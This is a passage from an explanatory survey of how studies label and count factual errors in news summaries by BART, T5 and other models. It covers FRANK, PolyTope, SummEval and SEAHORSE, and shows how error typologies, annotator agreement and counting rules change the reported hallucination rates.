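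Other researchers give the disputed cases a label of their own, as Cao and Wang did, so that readers can calculate the error rate either way. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, sorted hallucinated spans from ten language models into "unwanted", "questionable" and "benign", where a benign one has the support of world knowledge, common sense or logic and a reader would accept or welcome it. The choice affects which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten. When questionable and benign spans also counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. (Bao and colleagues deliberately picked cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so these are not rates for ordinary text.)

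What a reader would welcome is a matter of taste, and Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticize the definition for that reason. They replace it with a logical one. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the article alone does not imply it but the article and outside knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

Here $D$ is the article, $E$ is knowledge of the world and $s$ is the summary sentence. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page. On average across the language models in the study, about 9% of sentences received this label, while GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. When error rates are that low, whether true additions count as errors could affect a comparison of two models more than any real difference between them.

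The definition still requires annotators to notice when they are using outside knowledge. According to one article in the data, Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. According to a model's summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would probably read these as the same claim and mark the summary as supported. Ding and colleagues classify it as out-dependent because a reader has to know that the Masters champion gets a green jacket.

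## Studies that sort errors by type

Labeling a span intrinsic or extrinsic shows where the wrong material came from, but not whether the summarizer got a name, a date or a whole event wrong. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups published more detailed error typologies and applied them to summaries by BART and older systems, but not T5.

### FRANK's seven categories

Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK, a set of labeled summaries, partly to find out which kinds of errors automatic checkers miss. They use separate categories for errors in a sentence's predicate (usually the verb), the main participants in the event or state it describes, and circumstances such as time and place. Two more categories cover the links between statements, and another two cover text that annotators can't match to the article.

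A short text about vaccines illustrates the categories. According to the text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA before they could run trials. They don't expect a COVID-19 vaccine this year, although trials have started. The table paraphrases most of the faulty statements about this text.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
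|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They say" a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, in a summary that never mentions scientists |
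| Discourse link | The order of statements or the logic between them | Scientists ran the trials, then sequenced the DNA. |
| Out of article | Information the article doesn't contain | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | A sentence too broken to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Three crowd workers judged each summary sentence, which they saw within the whole summary. They first decided whether the sentence was factual, meaning faithful to the article. Those who said no then chose one or more error categories. A sentence counted as wrong if most workers said so, and a summary counted as wrong if it had at least one wrong sentence.

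The researchers took 250 articles from each dataset, with summaries from five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, for a total of 2,250 summaries. The four XSum systems are those that Maynez and colleagues had studied.

On average, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. For each system, the table shows this error rate and the percentage of its errors in each of five of the seven categories. Some rows add up to more than 100%, presumably because one summary can contain several types of error.

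| System | Error rate | Entity | Out of article | Coreference | Circumstance | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | | |
| Plain recurrent network | 74.8 | 46 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Bottom-up | 62.6 | 56 | 6 | 17 | 6 | 21 |
| BERTSum | 27.2 | 37 | 13 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Pointer-generator | 26.5 | 46 | 4 | 39 | 0 | 21 |
| BART | 23.8 | 25 | 17 | 33 | 8 | 17 |
| **XSum** | | | | | | |
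| Pointer-generator | 96.9 | 28 | 34 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| TranS2S | 96.9 | 32 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| TConvS2S | 89.8 | 24 | 45 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| BERTS2S | 83.7 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 23 | 3 |

These rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the figures for BART and BERTSum (a summarizer with a pretrained BERT encoder), giving 27% for BART and 23% for BERTSum, so either the appendix or the main text must be wrong.

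The rates also seem to come from only about half of the data. A rate of 26.5% is impossible with 250 summaries, because 66 faulty ones would make 26.4% and 67 would make 26.8%. All nine rates and the paper's overall error rate of 60.0% fit 147 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 98 from XSum. With equal numbers of articles from each dataset, the same rates would give about 65% overall. *QAFactEval* (2021), which reuses the FRANK data, lists 33.2% of the validation part as consistent, so about 67% of those summaries have errors. With 147 summaries each, BART and BERTSum differ by five faulty summaries, too few to rank them.

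Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining improves factuality, especially on CNN/DailyMail, where BART and BERTSum have less than half the error rate of the bottom-up system. But the pointer-generator, which has no pretraining, does about as well as BART and BERTSum, probably because it copies so much of the article. It loses this advantage on XSum, where it has to reword the article and nearly every summary contains an error.

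Entity and coreference errors are the most common types on CNN/DailyMail, while out-of-article and entity errors dominate XSum. XSum has almost no coreference errors, mostly because its summaries are one sentence long, so a pronoun has no earlier sentence to refer to. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, coreference is the largest category, but the published shares are consistent with a total of just 24 summaries, eight with coreference errors and six with entity errors.

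Crowd workers probably missed some coreference errors. When two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third usually saw no error. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article knows who "she" is and doesn't notice that the summary never introduces her. Such a summary may confuse readers without telling them anything false, but it counts as factually wrong under FRANK's rules.

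### Entities, events and noun phrases

Goyal and Durrett wanted to know whether real errors resemble the artificial ones that researchers insert into good summaries to train automatic checkers such as FactCC. They distinguish three main types:

- **Entity errors** involve names, quantities or dates.
- **Event errors** involve what happened, or who did it.
- **Noun-phrase errors** involve other descriptions, such as a wrong or invented modifier.

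Each type can be intrinsic or extrinsic. A separate class, "other", takes ungrammatical, repetitive or badly garbled text.

An article about Apple's advertising in Australia illustrates the scheme. It mentions a lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, and a network operator, Telstra. A summary that names the lawyer "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error. Adding that he held a press conference, which the article doesn't mention, is an extrinsic event error. In the article, the lawyer said that Apple had never claimed the iPad would work on the local 4G network. A summary stating that the lawyer never made that claim contains an intrinsic event error, although every name in it is correct.

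Goyal and Durrett marked errors in 100 BART summaries from XSum and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic. They attribute many of the others to BART combining details from different parts of the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung labeled entities in BART's summaries and found a much higher extrinsic share, 94% (862 of the 917 unsupported entities). Looking only at entities probably explains part of the gap, because an annotator who checks names and dates one at a time can overlook a sentence that attributes a statement to the wrong person.

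For CNN/DailyMail, Goyal and Durrett annotated 50 of the outputs that Kryściński and colleagues had collected from ten older models. Most of the errors were intrinsic and concerned events, typically because the model had shortened a sentence or merged two. In one output, two Delaware boys are in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. Goyal and Durrett add that extrinsic errors, rare in these outputs, are even rarer in newer systems such as PEGASUS.

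The paper also gives an error rate of 14% for CNN/DailyMail, but that is the rate for single sentences in the FactCC data, not for these 50 outputs. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain about seven faulty items, so the finding that event errors dominate may be based on very few cases.

An experiment with automatic checkers gives better support to the claim that the two datasets produce different errors. Goyal and Durrett trained one checker on 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty summaries, was 78.7% on other XSum summaries but only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail. Guessing would give 50%. Checkers trained on artificial errors did better on CNN/DailyMail (64–77%) than on XSum (51–54%). The datasets also differ in length and wording, which may have contributed to the first checker's drop in accuracy.

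### Errors weighted by severity

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, adapted a framework for assessing translations and called the result PolyTope. An annotator marks a faulty segment and chooses one of eight error types and one of eight labels for its role in the sentence, such as subject, predicate or attribute. A fixed table then assigns a severity to that combination. The score for a summary is

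$$\text{Score} = \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{s} n_s\,w_s}{N}\right)\times 100$$

where $n_s$ is the number of errors of severity $s$, $w_s$ is the deduction for each, and $N$ is the number of words in the summary. The deductions for minor, major and critical errors are in the ratio 1:5:10. The paper's sample score sheets fit actual deductions of 0.5, 2.5 and 5. For example, SummaRuNNer, a system that extracts whole sentences, had 191 critical and 194 major errors in 9,880 words, which gives the published score of 85.43.

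Five of the eight types come under the heading "accuracy", and the other three concern fluency. Three of the accuracy types are false statements: intrinsic inaccuracy, extrinsic inaccuracy and reversed meaning (as when "push a button" becomes "don't push a button"). The other two are addition (irrelevant material from the article) and omission (a missing key point).

The table shows the accuracy errors of the six abstractive systems on the same 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. "Coverage" is a mechanism added to the pointer-generator to reduce repetition.

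| System | Addition | Omission | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Reversed | All accuracy errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 125 | 329 | 304 | 42 | 3 | 803 | 36.61 |
| Bottom-up | 207 | 287 | 68 | 4 | 3 | 569 | 67.99 |
| Pointer-generator | 117 | 286 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 417 | 72.55 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 143 | 256 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 415 | 77.80 |
| BERTSum | 165 | 213 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 385 | 81.52 |
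| BART | 135 | 115 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 252 | 89.37 |

The totals include additions and omissions, so they should not be quoted as counts of factual errors. Copying the first three sentences of each article produced 525 accuracy errors, more than twice as many as BART, but no false statements. SummaRuNNer also only copies sentences, and only 10 of its 150 summaries had no errors of any type. *QAFactEval* stopped counting additions and omissions, and classed 87.2% of the summaries in the validation half of this data as consistent with their articles.

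Huang and colleagues found two false statements in BART's 150 summaries, so at most 1.3% of those summaries were unfaithful, whereas FRANK reports a rate of 24% or 27% for BART on the same dataset. FRANK's coreference and grammar categories explain some of the difference, but they account for at most half of BART's faulty summaries in FRANK, which still leaves a rate of around 12%.

The annotators' task may explain more of the difference between the two studies. Laban and colleagues note that only one annotator labeled each PolyTope summary. Huang and colleagues report that a skilled annotator needed two to three minutes to read and 30 to 60 seconds to mark the errors. Someone looking for omissions, irrelevant details and repeated words in that time could easily miss a slightly wrong statement. Nobody has tested this explanation. The two studies do agree that the bottom-up system makes far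 more false statements than the pointer-generator.

The severity weights are also less informative than they sound, because they depend on an error's type and grammatical role, not on its consequences. A wrong age or a missing key sentence counts as critical, and so does the false claim that Brady Olson opened fire.

### One summary labeled three ways

Suppose an article reports that Norvik Ferries canceled its sailings to the island of Hesta on Tuesday, after engineers found a crack in the hull of its only ship. Chief executive Dana Reid apologized to passengers and said sailings would resume on Friday. The article adds that the ship has a café and two car decks. Nobody was hurt, but the article doesn't state this.

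A model produces this summary: "Norvik Ferries canceled its sailings to Hesta on Friday. She said one passenger broke an arm. The ship has a café and two car decks."

| Problem | FRANK | Goyal and Durrett | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" instead of Tuesday | Circumstance | Event, intrinsic | Intrinsic inaccuracy, critical |
| "She" has no antecedent | Coreference | – | – |
| The broken arm | Out of article | Event, extrinsic | Extrinsic inaccuracy, critical |
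| The café and car decks | – | – | Addition, major |
| No mention of the crack | – | – | Omission, critical |
| **Count** | 3 labels in 2 sentences | 2 spans | 4 errors |

The summary is faulty under all three schemes, but the number of errors is two, three or four depending on the scheme. Some of the labels are debatable. Goyal and Durrett's entity class includes dates, so another annotator might put "Friday" there. An annotator using PolyTope might count the missing name of the chief executive as a second omission.

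The summary has 25 words and deductions of 3 × 5 + 2.5 = 17.5, so its PolyTope score is 30. If the model had written "Tuesday" and replaced the sentence about the arm with "Dana Reid apologized to passengers", the summary would have no errors under FRANK or under Goyal and Durrett's scheme. It would still have two under PolyTope, for the café and the crack, and a score of 67.

### Different labels for the same summaries

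Real annotations are just as hard to match across datasets. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine labeled datasets and tried to convert the error types in four of them to one shared set. This set classifies errors as intrinsic or extrinsic and as noun phrase or predicate errors, with extra labels for sentences that are entirely wrong.

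FRANK's error types were the hardest to translate. FRANK defines an entity error as one that misstates a relation expressed in the article, and it puts invented material under "out of article". Tang and colleagues found that annotators had used the entity label for both, and they converted all entity errors to extrinsic ones. In their combined data, about half of the errors on CNN/DailyMail were then counted as extrinsic, whereas Goyal and Durrett had found mostly intrinsic errors. The conversion probably explains part of the difference, because entity errors are so common in FRANK's CNN/DailyMail data. About 70% of errors on XSum were extrinsic in the combined data, but Tang and colleagues left FRANK out of that figure.

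The types of errors found in BART's XSum summaries also depend on who labeled them. Goyal and Durrett's annotations contain more intrinsic errors, while Cao and Wang's contain more extrinsic noun-phrase errors. FRANK and the dataset from Maynez and colleagues cover the same XSum summaries, at most 1,000 of them, but their labels differ on whether 98 of these contain any error. Tang and colleagues settled those cases by hand.

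Researchers still use FRANK, but often with fewer distinctions. *InFi-Check* (2026), a study of fact-checking models, merges all of FRANK's error types into a single "hallucinated" class for its main comparison and notes that many items contain several types. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts the categories for checking summaries against the passages they cite, but omits the two for links between statements. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to label each factual sentence of a news summary as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The ferry summary has one sentence of each kind, and assigning these labels does not require deciding whether a date belongs to an entity or an event.

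## Human judgments of fine-tuned T5 summaries

None of the counts so far includes T5. Three studies published between 2020 and 2023 had people judge its news summaries, but only one asked annotators to count errors. The other two collected ratings and yes-or-no answers.

### A list of error types

Gabriel and colleagues needed real mistakes by a current model to test automatic measures of factual consistency. They took T5-base, the baseline version of T5, which had already been trained on news summaries, and fine-tuned it separately on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations that linguists wrote for summarization research.

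Annotators saw the article, the reference and T5's summary, and decided whether the summary was factual. They could answer "yes", "no", or "not sure" if the summary was too incoherent to judge. If they answered "no", they chose the number and types of errors from a list. The examples in the table come from the annotators' instructions.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | A name from the article in the wrong place | The UN headquarters in New York becomes the New York headquarters in the UN. |
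| Extrinsic entity | A name the article doesn't contain | A five-year-old called Eoin Collins becomes Vera. |
| Pronoun | A wrong pronoun | Elizabeth Sullivan becomes "he". |
| Verb | A negated verb | A woman who bought an old toilet block did not buy it. |
| Sentiment | An adjective replaced by its opposite | Camilla looks boring at a banquet instead of glamorous. |
| False quote | An invented statement attributed to someone | Alex Salmond talks about moving at the end of the month, not about voting down a Tory government. |

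Any other error went under "other". The list has no type for a wrong event, so the claim that Goldsmith "has been elected" mayor would have been hard to classify. Gabriel and colleagues gave incoherent summaries the highest error level and counted ambiguous imprecision as an error. Both rules raise the error count, and the incoherence rule counts bad writing together with false statements.

Slanted wording did not count as a factual error. For one article, the reference summary was "Should the UK remain a member of the EU?", and T5 generated "The UK should remain a member of the European Union?" Gabriel and colleagues accept both as factually consistent but note that T5's version reads like a leading question.

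### Errors in 78 of 100 summaries

The October 2020 version of the paper reports that a graduate student labeled 100 of T5's XSum summaries and found at least one error in 78 of them. No summary had more than three. The 95% confidence interval for the share of summaries with an error is about 69% to 85%.

T5 generated these summaries with top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the k most probable ones (here, k = 5). Gabriel and colleagues did not label a matching set of beam search summaries, so we can't tell from the 78% whether sampling caused some of the errors.

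The most common error type on XSum was the extrinsic entity error, followed by the false quote, which Gabriel and colleagues added to their list after reading T5's output. In their example, T5's summary quotes a British medical journal as saying that a blood test may help "save a man from having heart attacks". In the reference, doctors said that the test could more than halve hospital admissions for suspected heart attacks. Gabriel and colleagues explain the error by comparing T5's sentence with the reference rather than the article, which is risky because XSum's references are often unfaithful themselves.

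The 2021 revision has more labeled summaries, 250 from XSum and 250 from SAMSum, but gives no overall error rate. T5 generated them with "either beam search or sample-based decoding strategies", and the paper does not split the results by method. Neither version gives an error rate for T5 on CNN/DailyMail. In a discussion of references with artificial errors, the 2020 version says that at least 26% of XSum summaries and 15% of CNN/DailyMail summaries are correct. This probably refers to references that the error-inserting program left unchanged, in which case it does not imply an error rate of up to 85% for T5.

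The 2021 version also reports that its common error types cover 96.37% of all errors and that the researchers artificially inserted errors of the same types. They had no procedure for inserting false quotes, which had been the second most common type on XSum a year earlier. Either the new sample contained far fewer false quotes or the annotators classified them as another type.

### Inserted errors and real ones

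Gabriel and colleagues had a program insert the artificial errors into 500 reference summaries from each dataset. It swapped names for other names of the same kind, changed pronouns, negated verbs and replaced adjectives with their opposites, with up to three changes per summary. A useful measure's score should fall as the number of errors rises, but the ROUGE-L score did not always fall.

The table shows six of the ten measures tested on XSum. FEQA works like QAGS, the question-based method of Wang and colleagues, while SummaQA generates its questions from the article and looks for the answers in the summary. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts, and BLANC-Help measures how much the summary helps a model fill in words missing from the article. The last column gives each measure's correlation with the number of errors in T5's 250 XSum summaries. This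 correlation should be negative.

| Measure | Original reference | Up to three entity errors | Up to three other errors | Unrelated summary | Correlation with T5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| SummaQA (F1) | 4.48 | 3.13 | 4.14 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | 80.08 | −0.17 |
| BLANC-Help | 5.99 | 5.30 | 5.97 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
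| ROUGE-3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 5.44 | 0.07 |

FEQA was most sensitive to inserted entity errors, which moved its score almost halfway from that of the original reference to that of an unrelated summary. It was useless on T5's own errors. BERTScore correlated most strongly with the number of those errors, but the correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

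The inserted errors look much easier to detect than they are. The paper reports a correlation of −1.00 between BERTScore and the number of inserted errors, but that correlation uses only three points, the average scores at one, two and three errors. The published p-values match a sample of three. Averaging over hundreds of summaries removes nearly all the variation between individual summaries, so a measure can fall steadily on average as errors are added and still not help to tell which of two summaries has more errors. The correlations for T5 use individual summaries, where differences in topic and wording can easily outweigh the effect of one wrong name.

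The ranking of the measures also varies from sample to sample. In the 2020 sample of 100 summaries, SummaQA did best, with a correlation of −0.22 once false quotes and "other" errors were left out, and BERTScore's correlation was close to zero. In 2021, Gabriel and colleagues tested ten measures on two datasets. Two of the 20 correlations were significant at the 5% level in the right direction, BERTScore's on XSum and SummaQA's on SAMSum (−0.14). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. They conclude that inserted errors are useful for weeding out poor measures but can't replace summaries labeled by people, and their results support at least the second claim.

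### Ratings on CNN/DailyMail

The human judgments of T5 on CNN/DailyMail are ratings from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which covers 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarization scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. One was consistency, which requires that the article imply every statement in the summary.

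The experts gave T5 an average consistency score of 4.93. The table compares this score with those of other systems and adds the average length of the copied passage that each word of a summary belongs to. The last column is calculated from the averages, as explained below.

| System | Consistency | Copied passage, in words | Summaries that may have lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 4.98 | 57.8 | 1–7 |
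| BART | 4.94 | 15.3 | 2–19 |
| T5 | 4.93 | 13.0 | 2–22 |
| PEGASUS (dynamic mix) | 4.85 | 11.6 | 4–46 |
| Pointer-generator | 4.65 | 26.1 | 9–100 |
| Bottom-up | 4.25 | 12.6 | 19–100 |

About 98% of the words in T5's summaries come from the article. Copying makes errors less likely, but it can't fully explain T5's higher score, because the bottom-up system copies passages of about the same length and scored much lower. The comparison with the bottom-up system is better evidence for the benefits of pretraining than a comparison with the pointer-generator alone, which copies twice as much.

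T5's average score of 4.93 does not show how many of its summaries contained an error. Three experts each rated 100 summaries, and their 300 ratings fell about 21 points short of the maximum in total. One expert might have taken a single point off each of 21 summaries, or all three might have given very low scores to two summaries, since one summary can lose at most 12 points. The definition of consistency requires annotators to penalize hallucinated facts but does not specify how many points to deduct for each one.

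Some of the missing points may not reflect errors. The experts also took off about six points for copying an article's first three sentences, although this can hardly produce a false statement. The human-written references averaged only 4.47, partly because they contained links and teasers for other stories, which the experts treated as hallucinations.

Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the experts' scores and the crowd workers'. In one summary of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" instead of on camera, and the pronouns suggest that a tourist fell. The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd workers 3.4. Another summary of the story was accurate but repetitive, with the incident caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0, while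 the crowd workers gave it 3.2, less than they gave the false one. Fabbri and colleagues think the crowd workers let their overall impression of a summary affect every score.

The experts' scores look more reliable, though the experts needed a second round of scoring. In that round they could see each other's scores and reconsider large disagreements, and their agreement then rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

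### Yes-or-no labels on XSum

For XSum, the largest set of judgments comes from *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,000 summaries in six languages. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to six questions about each summary, including one about attribution, another name for faithfulness.

The collection includes T5-base, T5-XXL (about 11 billion parameters), and a T5-base that the researchers stopped fine-tuning after 250 steps. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for XSum and for the English part of XL-Sum, a later dataset that also uses BBC articles.

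| Summaries | XSum, comprehensible | XSum, attributable | XL-Sum, attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 100 | 54 | 60 |
| T5-base, 250 steps | 96 | 32 | 59 |
| T5-base | 96 | 42 | 65 |
| T5-XXL | 99 | 58 | 68 |

Raters could understand nearly all of T5-base's XSum summaries but considered fewer than half of them fully supported. That share was 16 points higher for the larger model, and 23 points higher for T5-base on a different dataset, even though the articles came from the same broadcaster. These comparisons are approximate because most articles went to only some of the systems.

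If every answer other than "yes" counted as an error, T5-base would have an error rate of 58% on XSum, well below the 78% that Gabriel and colleagues found for a model of the same size. Their random sampling might explain part of the gap, but results for XSum's reference summaries suggest that annotation matters a lot. At most 46% of the references were unsupported according to the raters' answers in *SEAHORSE*, compared with 76.9% under the unanimity rule of Maynez and colleagues. The choice of model or decoding method can't explain this difference, because people wrote the references.

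The text shown to the raters may explain some of this. Two of the paper's three example articles open with what looks like the headline, such as one about a diplodocus skeleton "bought for Denmark museum". XSum's usual input omits the headline, which often contains the names and events missing from the rest of the text. If raters saw headlines throughout, they could have marked many summaries as supported that other annotators would have rejected.

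A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the labels as an automatic measure predicted raters' attribution answers with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-L. The task was easier than in the tests by Gabriel and colleagues, where every correlation was far lower. The model had to predict a yes or no rather than a number of errors, and many of the summaries came from barely trained systems, whose output is easy to tell apart from good summaries.

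### From a label to a count

Yes-or-no labels can't be converted into error counts. Even for the 100 summaries that Gabriel and colleagues described in 2020, the published figures don't determine the exact total. If 78 summaries had between one and three errors each, and at least one had three, there were between 80 and 234 errors.

A narrower estimate needs an assumption about how errors are distributed. The simplest is that they occur independently and at the same average rate λ in every summary, which makes the number per summary follow a Poisson distribution. The share of summaries without errors then determines the rate:

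$$P(\text{no errors}) = e^{-\lambda} = 0.22 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = -\ln 0.22 \approx 1.51$$

That would mean about 151 errors in the 100 summaries. Under the same assumption, though, about seven summaries would have four or more errors, and the annotator found none that did. Perhaps a single sentence doesn't have room for that many separate mistakes, or perhaps the annotator counted some together as one. Either way, 151 is probably too high. For T5-base in *SEAHORSE*, there is no maximum number of errors per summary to check such an estimate against, and some of the answers that weren't "yes" may have been "unsure".

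## How annotator agreement and counting rules change the rate

One graduate student judged that 78 of T5's 100 XSum summaries contained errors, and another reader might have counted differently. Studies with several annotators depend less on one person's judgment, but changing the rule that combines the same labels can change the error rate by more than ten percentage points.

### Agreement beyond chance

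Two annotators who call nearly every summary faulty will agree most of the time even if neither opens the article. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. $P_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

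Suppose two annotators check 100 summaries. They agree that 85 are faulty and 5 are correct. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator calls five of those faulty. Each has then called 90 summaries faulty, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of summaries. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Fleiss's kappa works for three or more annotators. $P_o$ becomes the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and $P_e$ comes from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

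$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing labels. It also suits rating scales because it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In the example, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

All three measures depend on how common errors are. If the two annotators had each called half the summaries faulty and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. Most XSum summaries contain errors, so even careful annotators can get a low kappa on them.

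### The published figures

The table gives the agreement figures for the studies described so far. The figures for Wang, for Cao and Wang, and for Cao, Dong and Cheung come from the overview of nine datasets by Liyan Tang and colleagues, who list them all as kappas.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | 3 trained annotators | Each word: faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67–0.73 (Fleiss) |
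| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | 3 crowd workers | Whether a sentence is wrong | 0.58 (Fleiss) |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | The category of error | 0.39 (Fleiss) |
| FRANK | Crowd majority and one expert | Sentences | 0.86 (Cohen) |
| Falke and colleagues | 3 crowd workers and experts | Correctness | 0.65 (kappa) |
| Gabriel and colleagues | 3 experts / 2 experts | T5's XSum summaries | 0.32 / 0.44 (alpha) |
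| Wang and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | Sentences, XSum / CNN/DailyMail | 0.34 / 0.51 |
| Cao and Wang | 2 experts | Words, XSum / CNN/DailyMail | 0.35 / 0.45 |
| Cao, Dong and Cheung | 2 authors and 3 students | Entities | 0.81 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Crowd workers | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.49 (alpha) |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 3 experts, first / second round | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.41 / 0.71 (alpha) |

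Deciding whether an article supports one name is easier than finding every unsupported word in a sentence, so these figures don't show which annotators were more careful.

Alongside its agreement score of 0.58, FRANK reports that an average of 91% of workers sided with the majority on whether a sentence was wrong. With three workers and two possible answers, that share cannot fall below 67%. At 91%, one worker disagreed with the other two on about 27% of the sentences.

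Workers agreed even less on the category of error, although Pagnoni and colleagues calculated this agreement only for sentences that all three workers had called wrong. Workers often confused predicate and circumstance errors with "out of article", apparently because they disagreed about whether the article gave them enough information to check a claim. FRANK's overall error rates are therefore more reliable than its breakdown by type.

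Agreement between FRANK's workers and an expert was 0.86, well above Falke's 0.65, which rose to at most 0.74 with more than nine workers. Pagnoni and colleagues credit their typology with making the yes-or-no decision more objective. That may be right, but they also required workers to score at least 85% on a qualification test and blocked those who missed too many planted errors. The two studies also used different articles and experts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the typology.

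The size of the expert's sample is also unclear. The paper describes it as 20 summaries and 201 data points, where each data point is a sentence. But FRANK's summaries average 2.2 sentences, so 201 sentences would come from about 90 summaries. Ten articles from each dataset would have exactly 90 system outputs, which suggests that the sample was 20 articles rather than 20 summaries.

Gabriel and colleagues measured agreement on 30 XSum summaries and had one expert annotate the rest. If their alpha of 0.32 measures agreement on whether a summary contains an error, and about 78% of those summaries did, then two annotators disagreed on roughly 23% of them. The two annotators could have found the same error rate, if their disagreements canceled out, or rates as much as 23 points apart.

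High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. The crowd workers in Fabbri's study agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round, but their scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores.

### BERTS2S at 65, 73 and 84 percent

The first three rows of the table show error rates for BERTS2S's XSum summaries, which both Maynez and colleagues and the FRANK team labeled. The last two rows cover all 2,500 summaries that Maynez's annotators marked, including the journalists' references. The second-to-last row is the average of the published rates, and the last row comes from *TRUE*, which applied a majority rule to the same annotations.

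| Summaries | Annotators | Rule for an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | Trained | All three mark the same word, and not all three judge the summary true | 65.3% |
| BERTS2S | Trained | All three mark the same word | 73.1% |
| BERTS2S | Crowd | A majority calls the sentence wrong | 83.7% |
| All five sources | Trained | All three mark the same word | 76.6% |
| All five sources | Trained | A majority finds a hallucination | 89.8% |

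The second and third rows differ in more than the counting rule. FRANK used crowd workers, counted sentences made meaningless by bad grammar as errors, and covered fewer articles. If its rates come from 98 articles, as the published figures suggest, the 95% confidence interval around 83.7% runs from about 75% to 90%. Chance could account for part of the ten-point gap.

The last two rows show the rule's effect more clearly because they use the same summaries and the same annotators' marks. Changing the rule adds 13 points to the rate. FRANK's average for its four XSum systems is 92%, close to the 89.8% from trained annotators under a majority rule. So the two groups of annotators probably differed much less in strictness than the published rates suggest.

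Most of those 13 points seem to come from requiring all three annotators to mark a word in common. Laban and colleagues recalculated agreement on these annotations and got a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80. If that figure refers to yes-or-no labels for whole summaries, the annotators disagreed on only about 5% of them, and all three would have found something wrong in roughly 88%, compared with the 76.6% in which their marks overlapped.

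The pointer-generator's summary of the Goldsmith story shows how that could happen. One annotator might mark "UKIP leader Nigel", another might mark "has been elected as the new mayor", and the third might mark the final words about a new Conservative MP. All three would have found the summary unfaithful, but it would count as faithful under the published rule.

The gap between systems also changes. The pointer-generator's error rate is 2.2 percentage points higher than BERTS2S's in Maynez's study and 13.2 points higher in FRANK. Grammar errors may explain much of this difference. They make up 13% of the pointer-generator's errors in FRANK but only 3% of BERTS2S's, and Maynez's annotators had to ignore a summary's general quality when they looked for hallucinations.

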